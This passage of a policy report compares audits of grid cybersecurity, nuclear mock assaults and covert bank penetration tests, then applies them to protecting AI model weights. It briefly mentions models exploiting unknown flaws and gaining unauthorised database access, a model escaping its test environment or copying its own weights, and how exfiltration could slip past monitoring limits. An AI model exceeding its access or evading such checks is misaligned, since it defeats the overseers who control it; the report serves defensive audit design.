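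Some changes happen without anyone at the utility deciding on them. FERC's 2026 report describes AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same networked environments as systems that the CIP standards protect. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found that utilities generally controlled these tools but handled the tools' access differently. The lesson concerns three requirements of CIP-004, which cover authorising and removing access to protected systems and sensitive information.

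Ampyx Cyber argues that access approvals rely on the tool staying roughly the same until the next review. But a vendor may add features to software the utility already uses, or replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and an administrator may connect the tool to more data. Replacing the model may not alter any item in the configuration that CIP-010 requires the utility to record, so the usual check for changes could miss it. This is Ampyx's own interpretation, and FERC did not attribute the errors in control-centre ratings to AI.

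For example, a utility might approve an AI assistant in August to search equipment manuals. In October, the vendor adds a feature that connects the assistant to the utility's document system, which contains a diagram of the control centre's network. The approval still shows what managers authorised, but the assistant can now read more than that. An auditor would notice only by comparing the tool's current permissions with the approval.

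Ampyx suggests events that should make a utility reconsider its approval of a tool, including new permissions, new connections to data, a new model version, and a change in whether a person has to approve the tool's actions. When permissions change, it recommends recording the old and new permissions and the results of an access test. With such records, auditors could check whether an old approval still applied.

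### What a clean audit does establish

A clean audit doesn't prove that a utility can stop an intruder, but it is evidence of how the utility runs its systems. If the audit's scope covers the relevant requirements, it shows that the utility inventories its important devices, removes access when people leave, evaluates and installs patches, and keeps security logs. It also shows that staff have maintained these practices for some time, because three years of consistent records are hard to produce at short notice.

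Utilities need basic practices such as listing their devices and keeping logs before they can do anything more ambitious. Engineers cannot patch devices they do not know about, and investigators need logs to trace an intruder. Removing old accounts and fixing flaws that have been public for a year will also stop some attackers.

A clean sample is stronger evidence against a widespread weakness than against an isolated one. Suppose that, before the audit, someone believes there is a 30% chance that 100 of a utility's 1,000 devices are unpatched and a 70% chance that all are patched. If auditors check 29 devices at random and find them all patched, that person's estimate should fall to about 2%. If the person instead suspected that a single device was unpatched, the same result would lower the estimate only from 30% to 29%.

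Even if an intruder got in through one device, a well-run network should have fewer old passwords and unpatched devices for them to use next.

### Comparing audit results with break-ins

A researcher could test whether audit results reflect how well utilities stop intruders by comparing those results with how often intruders get in. FERC's staff reports do not allow that comparison because they omit the utilities' names and do not link the lessons they describe to later incidents. NERC's enforcement statistics do not allow it either, because the risk grades for violations are staff estimates of danger and do not show whether an attacker succeeded.

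Counting known breaches would also mislead. A utility with good logs is more likely to notice an intruder than one with poor logs. If the first reports two intrusions and the second reports none, compliance would appear to increase the risk of intrusion. Large utilities may also attract more attackers and commit more violations because they perform more tasks. This could make compliance look more protective than it is.

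A controlled test would avoid much of this. The same team of testers could try to break into a random selection of utilities without knowing their audit results, and researchers could then compare the team's success rate with the number of audit findings. The study would have to be large. Suppose the testers reached a protected system at 30% of the utilities with few findings and 50% of those with many. Researchers would need about 93 utilities in each group, or 186 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total is nearly half of the roughly 400 companies that FERC counts in its paperwork estimates for the standards on patching, logs and access.

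A smaller study could detect only a larger difference, but if testers got into most of a few dozen utilities with clean audits, that would be enough to show that a clean audit doesn't mean an intruder would fail. NERC and the regions already hold the audit results, but they would need the utilities' agreement or a new requirement to get the testers' results.

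## Inspections that include simulated attacks

Regulators of nuclear plants and large banks already collect evidence from simulated attacks. In the United States, inspectors watch armed teams stage mock assaults on nuclear plants. In Britain and the European Union, financial regulators oversee covert attacks by hired hackers on banks' live systems.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made NERC's standards enforceable, also requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate security at nuclear plants at least once every three years. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to get past a plant's guards. NRC must also deal with conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

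The mock attackers have to stay within the design basis threat, a set of adversary characteristics, equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defeat. Their goal is a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Two facilities that process highly enriched uranium must also defend against theft.

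NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how NRC ran the inspections in 2025. In their first week on site, inspectors toured the plant, reviewed its written strategy and ran tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then wrote attack scenarios with advice from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. Two weeks later, a second guard force fought mock attackers with laser equipment while the plant's normal guards stayed on duty. The table gives the possible results and the 2025 totals.

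| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers simulated destroying part of the target set before the guards stopped them | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers simulated destroying or disabling the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a failure in running the exercise, left no reliable result | 0 |

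NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of the weather and one because government funding had lapsed. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. It graded each resulting finding as having very low security significance, although the attackers had simulated enough destruction to threaten the reactor's core or its spent fuel.

An effective exercise shows that one guard force stopped one team, on a day the plant knew about, when the team used only tactics within the defined threat. If a plant would lose one such assault in five, a single exercise would reveal the weakness 20% of the time, and two independent exercises 36% of the time. A loss is stronger evidence of a weakness, but it can mislead because simulated weapons and safety pauses may help either side.

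In a background paper from early 2026, NRC staff wrote that simulated attack exercises still reveal weaknesses that security plans do not readily show, even at plants that have been through many inspections. For example, after watching exercises, NRC advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another.

Force-on-force exercises test guards, barriers and alarms. The NRC inspects cybersecurity separately, and the cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of its 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.

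### Who runs the mock assaults

The NRC has run exercises of this kind since 1991. By 1998, mock attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested (47%), even though owners had strengthened security in advance, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) by Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer and reinstated it after staff members took their objections to the press. The current programme dates from November 2004.

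Lyman estimates that 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year and says they have improved significantly. The two failure rates don't show precisely how much, because the NRC also changed the tests.

The nuclear industry manages the two attacking teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its lobbying group, runs one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run the other. NRC's background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: the attackers are independent of the plant, NRC supplies standard laser equipment, and NRC writes the scenarios. None of these applies when NRC observes an exercise that a plant runs for itself.

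That matters because of a decision in April 2026. In February, King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, had asked NRC's commissioners to approve several changes on behalf of the agency's staff. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded their answer:

- NRC will describe exercise results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. Under the staff's proposal, it drops the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer issues a violation because a plant lost.
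- A plant may write the scenario itself. NRC chooses the targets, attack routes and features of the threat, and approves the result.
- NRC will run one exercise at each inspection. Its staff had wanted two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.
- After the cycle that ends in 2028, NRC will stop running exercises and observe one that the plant conducts. Staff must submit a plan for the transition by June 2028.

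Staff argued that the old labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. They also acknowledged that without the labels, outsiders might think plants were less accountable for fixing deficiencies. Under the proposal, the annual report to Congress would no longer give formal results, so the public would be unable to compare later years with the table above.

Lyman calls the move to plant-run exercises legally dubious. By law, the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, so the dispute is partly over whether watching a plant's own exercise is enough. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), NRC says that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios, which partly answers the worry about plants writing their own tests. The transition plan will still have to settle who will supply independent attackers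 after 2028.

### Covert attacks on banks

In threat-led penetration testing, hired testers imitate the attackers a bank is most likely to face. They work against its live systems without its security staff knowing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation. A threat-led test also covers an institution's people and processes.

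The Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators have run such a programme, CBEST, since 2014. Regulators usually choose which firms to test, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, but a firm can ask for a test, and a regulator can request one after an incident. In the EU, regulators used the TIBER-EU framework, whose method the Commission has written into binding rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

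The EU rules cover the most important banks and several other kinds of large financial company, such as payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a company if its risks do not justify a test. The table shows the stages of a test.

| Stage | Main steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank appoints a small control team, hires testers, and has its board approve the scope | Scope due within six months of the authority's notice |
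| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies the likely attackers; the control team's leader chooses at least three scenarios | Typically about four weeks |
| Attack | Testers try to reach agreed objectives, called flags | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | The bank tells its defenders about the test; they and the testers write reports and replay the attack | Within ten weeks of the attack's end |
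| Remediation | The bank submits a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them | Within eight weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

With the longest deadlines and the shortest attack, a test lasts about 60 weeks. CBEST has four similar phases.

#### Who knows about the test

Only the control team, the board, the testers, the threat-intelligence firm and the authority know about the test during the attack, and they refer to it by a code name where possible. The Commission's reason for this secrecy is that defenders who knew about the test would be more alert than usual. If an employee notices the testers, the control team has to stop the response from escalating and propose a way to continue the test in secret.

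The warning that utilities get before a CIP audit would spoil a test of whether staff spot an intruder on an ordinary day.

#### How the rules protect live systems

The Commission acknowledges that testers could crash critical systems or damage or expose data. The control team must assess these risks beforehand and keep reviewing them. The rules forbid testers to:

- destroy equipment without authorisation
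- make uncontrolled changes to systems or information
- deliberately interrupt critical functions
- attack systems outside the agreed scope

The testers report at least weekly, and the control team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption. Afterwards, the testers must remove any malware and backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

#### What success and failure show

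The result depends partly on who carries out the simulated attack. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire a less experienced team if it acts to reduce the added risk. Banks that EU law classes as significant must always use outside testers. With the authority's approval, other companies can use their own staff, but they must bring in outside testers every three tests.

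Testers also have less time than a patient attacker. Some of Volt Typhoon's intrusions lasted more than 20 times as long as the minimum test. To save time when testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network. The rest of the test then checks the bank's inner defences, but it does not show that an outsider could have got that far alone.

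Testers who reach a flag without help have shown that a route into the bank existed. A failed attempt shows only that the bank withstood that team during that period, under rules that real attackers ignore. It is more informative when the testers were skilled and the defenders detected them, because the bank then knows which control worked.

DORA sets no pass mark. The authority issues an attestation if the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag. Neither the attestation nor a clean CIP audit proves that an organization kept attackers out.

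### What the testers found in British firms

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password, so the count is not a failure rate. The regulators did not publish how many firms' defences failed completely.

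The weaknesses themselves are more useful. Testers exploited:

- unpatched or inconsistently configured systems
- weak passwords, and passwords that staff had stored in spreadsheets or shared folders
- accounts with more access than they needed
- poor separation between parts of a network, including between development systems and live ones
- monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the removal of data
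- help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling

Several of these weaknesses correspond to CIP requirements on patches, passwords and access. A CIP auditor could find an unpatched server or an unnecessary account in the records. The help desk is harder to judge from records, because the written procedure may tell staff to verify every caller, but an employee might still reset a password for a persuasive stranger. A tester can check this by calling the help desk and asking for a reset.

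The simulated attackers included state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved compromised suppliers, deception of staff, and insiders. The regulators advise firms to check both that staff have made a fix and that it reduces the firm's exposure.

### Objections to simulated attacks

The EU accepts some risk to live banking systems to make its tests realistic. The NRC avoids most of the risk at nuclear plants by simulating weapons and explosives and keeping a separate guard force on duty, which makes the exercise less realistic. In a grid control centre, a tester's mistake could open a circuit breaker or cut off an operator's view of the grid, so there is a stronger case for stopping a simulated attack before its final step.

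Testing a bank takes at least three outside testers for 12 weeks or more, as well as the threat-intelligence firm and the bank's own control team. To limit this burden, the Commission restricts the tests to institutions important enough to justify them and lets companies that share systems or suppliers take part in one test. NRC has cut its own effort. King estimated that a force-on-force inspection with two exercises would take 144 to 208 hours, compared with about 393 under the existing procedure. The 144-hour estimate assumes that the plant writes the scenarios, which would save 64 hours but weaken a safeguard against conflicts of interest.

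Thirteen assessments in a year cover few of Britain's financial firms, and the NRC tests each nuclear plant only once every three years. British regulators publish the common findings so that other firms can use them, and in 2024 they introduced a similar scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms. Nuclear plants must also run their own exercises every year. These measures give regulators little information about a particular institution in the years between its tests.

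A test built around a defined threat can miss an unfamiliar one. Lyman points out that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by aircraft or drones. EU rules allow one scenario to use an invented future threat, and the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments.

NRC staff, by contrast, plan to evaluate a scoring system the industry is developing that would limit how many features of the defined threat one scenario can combine. They also plan to stop live testing of some tactics, such as entry through narrow unattended openings, which they say are hard to simulate fairly. Staff argue that the limit would make scenarios more realistic for a private guard force to face. But if real attackers combined more features than the limit allowed, no exercise would have tested the plant against that combination.

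NRC does not publish its inspection schedule, but the plant knows when the attackers are coming. It also receives their detailed plans, because its staff have to prepare the simulations and the instructions for the people controlling the exercise. After outside feedback, NRC is extending the gap between the planning and exercise weeks from two weeks to three, starting in 2027. Banks avoid much of this problem by keeping their simulated attacks secret, although the control team and the board still know months ahead.

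### Testing a utility this way

The CIP standards do not require utilities to undergo threat-led tests. If the utility in the patching example underwent one, the control team could start the testers off with an engineer's password as a leg-up. Once inside the perimeter, the testers would probably scan the network and find the forgotten management controller on cc-app3. They could use its old firmware to take over the server, then stop after proving they could open the screen for operating circuit breakers.

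The testers could just as easily have taken another route and never touched the controller. They need only one way in, so their report would not show whether the other 999 devices had their patches or whether the utility had removed every departed employee's access on time. Records and samples are better evidence on those points. Each kind of evidence can also help guide the search for the other. Auditors who learned about the controller from the testers could ask about the management controllers of every server, and testers could start with devices whose patch records are missing.

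The EU's shared tests could be a model for examining the contractor that controls 2,000 MW for four operators. When several financial companies jointly test a technology supplier they all use, at least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. A similar test of the four operators would cover the contractor's control centre.

A utility would also need to know how the region would treat the findings. Leaving the controller off the inventory could breach a CIP requirement, and the region would expect the utility to report it. A utility that faced a penalty for each weakness would have reason to hire lenient testers and set a narrow scope. The Commission encourages authorities not to let officials who manage a test supervise the same bank during the test, partly to promote learning. The NRC has chosen to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. Both approaches make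 candour less risky, but they also weaken the pressure to fix what the testers find unless somebody checks the repairs.

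## Applying the method to the protection of AI model weights

An AI developer that keeps a model private sells access to it over the internet and stores its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on computers the developer owns or rents. Anyone who copies all the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would gain direct access to the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

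Many of the tasks involved in keeping a utility's equipment running also apply to keeping an AI developer's model weights secret. Both organizations need to know which machines matter, who can reach them and when people lost access.

### Five levels of protection

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and skill, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

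| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

These levels describe results, whereas a CIP requirement such as the 35-day patch evaluation prescribes an action. An auditor can check from records whether an action was taken, but someone first has to decide which actions are enough to meet a level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's report by the security company Irregular, says RAND recommended preliminary benchmarks for each level. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

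RAND also identified 38 ways to attack the weights, in nine groups. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists running unauthorised code first, which includes exploiting flaws with or without an available patch. The second group is the use of compromised credentials. Other attacks use suppliers, physical access to machines or people inside the company. Perfect patch records would therefore cover only a small part of the list.

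Later work has concentrated on the top level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first set of requirements for it, starting with measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A web edition of the standard (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families and aims for this level by 2028 or 2029. It adapts NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is developing the standard with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

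Other proposals rely on government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres to help them detect threats.

There is little public evidence of where developers stand on RAND's scale. *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, and the speaker noted that nobody had said this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts them at roughly SL3. Both are individual estimates that are not based on a published audit.

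If the 2026 estimate is right, developers can probably stop criminals but not a determined state. The same analysis describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows why an audit should include contractors.

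### Which audit duties cover weights

Illinois has the only US law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

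The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe those practices, so the auditor has to judge the developer largely against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to review access to its weights every week and another promises a review every year. If both are nine days late, both have deviated, although the first has reviewed access far more often. The law requires developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare the promises, but developers may redact details to protect their security.

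The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. A developer might argue that a model has been released if customers can use it over the internet, even though nobody outside the company has its weights. The more natural reading covers those weights, since the developer has not released them and a thief would gain just as much from copying them. Auditors would need to write down which reading they used, because it determines whether the most widely used models are in scope.

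The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also describe how the audit was done, and NERC's public reports on utilities would benefit from doing the same. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The law is weaker on thefts themselves. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would have no duty under that definition to tell the state, unless the theft led to one of the other harms on the list.

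Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely followed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but added an audit requirement. SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's first year, explains that it relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies can check their claims. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new state centre will independently evaluate advanced models and help officials review the companies' frameworks.

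California has also begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026:

- Under SB 813, a state agency must take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.
- Under AB 1405, the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, and registered auditors must follow independence rules.

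It is unclear whether a check on weight security would be a covered audit. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an audit of whether an AI system or model complies with state law, or an assessment of the system or model against an advanced safety standard. A review of a company's network and staff access might not qualify, because it examines the company rather than the model.

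President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls concern what models can do and whether they hack other systems, but not theft of weights. An auditor could examine whether a model might break out of its test environment without examining the company's defenses against thieves, though the two subjects overlap if a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer.

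The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist.

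In the European Union, developers can choose to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories commit to protecting unreleased weights, including by keeping a register of where they are stored.

| Rule or commitment | Status in December 2026 | Independent audit | Weight security |
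|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 2028 | Required every year | Covered, against the developer's own framework |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | Covered in the published framework |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; agency must act by January 2028 | Sets up a way to approve verifiers | Depends on the standards they use |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; register by January 2029 | Regulates auditors | Depends on whether the audit is "covered" |
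| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Not required; state centre evaluates models | Follows the same template as California and Illinois |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Promised by the six companies | Absent from the four layers |
| EU code of practice | Published; voluntary | No equivalent of the Illinois duty | Covered |

Tam reported in *United States* in late November that Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require audits nationally. If Congress passes one, Illinois can let developers comply with the federal rules instead, provided those rules require equivalent independent audits.

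### Inventories for an invented developer

None of these rules gives auditors a common list of evidence to request. The design below adapts the CIP evidence request to a hypothetical developer that sells access to four models and is training others. It is an illustration, not a regulator's proposal, and its numbers are invented.

| Inventory | What a row records | Rows | How auditors would check it |
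|---|---|---|---|
| Protected models | Name, stage of development, required security level | 8 | All |
| Stored copies of weights | Model, location, encryption, approver, creation and deletion dates | 40 | All |
| People who can read or copy weights | Job, reason for access, approval date, last use | 45 | All |
| Administrators who can grant that access | The systems they control | 12 | All |
| Outside companies with access | Service, systems they can reach, contract dates | 5 | All |
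| AI agent roles | Underlying model, tools, accounts, everything the agent can reach | 60 | All |
| Service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems | Owner, program, permissions | 180 | Software checks all; auditors repeat a sample |
| Machines that load weights to run a model | Location, software, permitted connections | 6,000 | Software checks all; auditors repeat a sample |

The first six lists contain 170 rows, few enough for an audit team to check each one. Under NERC's sampling table, auditors would examine 23 of the 45 people and 16 of the 40 copies. If one person had kept access he no longer needed, a random sample of 23 would include him 51% of the time. Checking all 45 people would be sure to include him and would mean reviewing 22 more files.

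The agent list is the least familiar. Developers increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools and logins of their own. One agent role may run thousands of times a day, so the inventory should describe the role, while session logs record each run. If an agent works through an employee's login, it can reach whatever that employee can. If 30 of the 45 people use agents this way, 75 actors could read the weights, and a list of people would omit the 30 agents. Including agents is prudent because models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to GovAI's report.

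The developer also needs separate lists of the stored copies of the weights and the machines that run the model. A running model has its weights in the memory of many machines at once, and someone could take them from any of those machines. If the developer listed only files in storage, an auditor could find all 40 copies in order and never ask about the 6,000 machines running the model.

### The two rounds of requests

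In the first round, the developer would supply these inventories, its written rules for copying and moving weights, and a diagram of every network connection out of the protected systems. It would also explain which systems it considered and left out, as utilities do in CIP audits. Auditors would then request records for particular rows in the inventories.

| Row | Records for the second round | What auditors verify |
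|---|---|---|
| A stored copy | Approval, log of every read on chosen dates, proof of deletion | Only approved accounts read it, and it did not outlast its approval |
| A person | Reason for access, approval, time of removal | The reason still holds, or staff removed access on time |
| A service account | Its permissions and the program that uses it | It can do only what the program needs |
| An agent role | Permissions before and after each change, session logs | Someone approved each change, and the agent stayed within its limits |
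| A machine | Software running on a chosen date, permitted connections, volume of outgoing data | Nothing unapproved ran, and no connection avoided the developer's limits |

At each step, the auditor would check whether the developer wrote a rule and whether staff followed it, as in NERC's worksheets. Checking for a written rule matters more in Illinois than it does for utilities, because the developer's published framework is the rule.

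Suppose an evaluation team copied one model to a test cluster on 6 March 2028, with approval to keep it for 30 days, and deleted it on 3 April. The inventory lists the copy as W-31 and gives both dates. The approval and proof of deletion are in order. But on 20 March an automatic backup copied the whole cluster to a general storage system that hundreds of employees can read.

Auditors would miss the backup if they only checked W-31 against its own paperwork, but they could find it from the storage system's log, which would show that a backup account had read the file on 20 March. They would ask where the data went and look for a matching row in the inventory. This works only if the log covers the test cluster and the developer has kept the log. The law requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but the law's audit section sets no such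 period for the supporting logs.

### What software could test all the time

A developer could automate much of this, and auditors could then test the software. Useful checks include comparing:

- every read of a weight file with the list of approved jobs
- people who have access with the current staff list
- files throughout the company's storage with digital fingerprints of known weights
- the volume of data leaving the protected systems with a set limit

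A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It identifies exact copies, but compressing the file or changing one number in it produces a different code, so searching for the fingerprint would miss a copy a thief had altered.

The limit on outgoing data deserves the most attention. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, occupies one terabyte. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. At ten megabits a second, the copy would take more than nine days, long enough for staff to notice if somebody is watching. Under CIP-007, utilities review logs from high-impact systems every 15 days, so a thief with the faster connection could finish two weeks before the next review.

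Auditors would have to check the total flow of data out of the protected systems, because a limit on each machine would not be enough. If a thief controlled all 6,000 machines and each could send ten megabits a second, they could send out the whole file in a little over two minutes, yet auditors who sampled 33 machines would find every setting correct. The developer would have to set a limit on the total that still left room for answers to its customers.

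Records also need to show when such a limit was off. A control that works 99.9% of the time is off for nearly nine hours a year, enough time to copy this model about 39 times over the faster connection.

Auditors can test the software by planting dummy violations without telling the staff who monitor it. They might move a fake weight file or create an account with excessive access. If the software catches all 29 random attempts, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of violations of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for a sample with no violations. The result gives no assurance about methods they did not try.

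### What carries over from CIP audits

Common evidence requests would be useful even among a few developers. Illinois lets each company choose its auditor, and each auditor has to describe its method. Without a shared workbook, one auditor might count stored copies of the weights and another might count everyone who can access them, so readers could not compare the two reports. Common requests would also spare a developer from preparing different evidence for Illinois, New York and the White House accord.

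Published verification steps would help define vague words. A framework might promise that the developer "limits" access to weights. A published step could have the auditor check that everyone on the access list has used their access in the past 90 days or has a written reason for keeping it. The developer could read that step in advance and object if it went beyond the promise, as utilities can when a worksheet is stricter than the standard.

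The rules for handling evidence are also worth copying. A thief could use the inventory of weight copies to locate them, and the list of people to choose whom to deceive or bribe. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read material on the company's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditors still need a way to prove later what they saw. The developer could keep the files in a locked store and give the auditors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The auditors could then detect any later change to a file without holding a list of targets.

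### What does not carry over

CIP auditors check utilities against requirements that FERC has approved for the whole industry. For model weights, the closest equivalents are RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 standard, and no US law makes either binding. An auditor could recommend that an Illinois developer follow the SL5 standard, but could record a deviation only if the developer had promised to follow it.

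AI systems also change faster than a utility's. A utility can run the same control server for many years, while an AI developer saves new versions of a model throughout training, moves work between data centres and gives agents new tools. An inventory from the start of an audit may be out of date by its end. Auditors could ask for inventories from several dates they choose afterwards, which would also stop a developer from putting its systems in order for just one day. Software that records each change would be better still.

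Qualified auditors are likely to be scarce. Illinois requires an auditor to have worked with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". It does not specifically mention expertise in stopping state hackers, though an auditor must show competence for the whole task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, notes that the institutions to carry out such assessments and the measurement methods they would use have yet to be built.

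Two audit firms have raised a related problem with the White House accord. Desai (2026), the chief executive of one, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the other firm, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who do poor work for less. Both firms sell audit services and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the concern is reasonable when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

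The largest difference is that a thief needs to succeed only once. A utility that finds an intruder can remove him, rebuild its servers and keep the grid running, but a developer cannot retrieve weights after somebody has copied them. Three years of good records would therefore offer little reassurance if the theft happened during the one lapse.

The owner may also not notice the theft, because the original file remains where it was and a government that used the model privately would have no reason to reveal it. Utilities find most of their reported violations themselves, and their regions use that history to decide what to examine. A developer with no reported thefts may have strong defences or poor logs, and an auditor can't tell which from its incident history.

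### Proposals for a NERC-like body

Several people have proposed an AI regulator that resembles the grid's. They mostly borrow its division of authority, in which an industry body writes rules under government supervision. This is separate from the comparison of evidence methods above.

Google's white paper proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modeled partly on NERC, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. The proposal also draws on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Google argues that such a body could act faster than an ordinary government agency. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal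 in July 2026 based on FINRA alone. Lawfare described a plan, then under White House review, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC.

CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* draws the closest parallel to the grid. It suggests that the companies' existing safety commitments and their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, could develop into a standards and enforcement body. It expects objections that the industry would police itself, set lax standards and might come to control its regulator, so it proposes giving a technically competent government agency power over the body and including civil society. Another Lawfare article also favours building on the Forum, and says that every major US developer except xAI belongs to it.

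For weights, such a body could require specific actions of every developer, which Illinois does not do. It could also assign auditors, so that a company could not replace a strict auditor the following year. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, which removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but the developer still chooses whom to hire.

The grid's history gives some reasons for caution. Although NERC already existed when Congress made its standards enforceable, the first CIP standards took more than two years to win approval. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that NERC is failing to adapt adequately to the grid's shift to wind and solar power. An AI body would face changes that large far more often.

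About 400 companies are subject to the main CIP standards, while six signed the White House accord. A body with six members would struggle to keep any one of them from dominating its rules. It also could not publish anonymous lessons, as FERC staff do, because readers could often guess which developer had, for example, left a backup of its weights in general storage.

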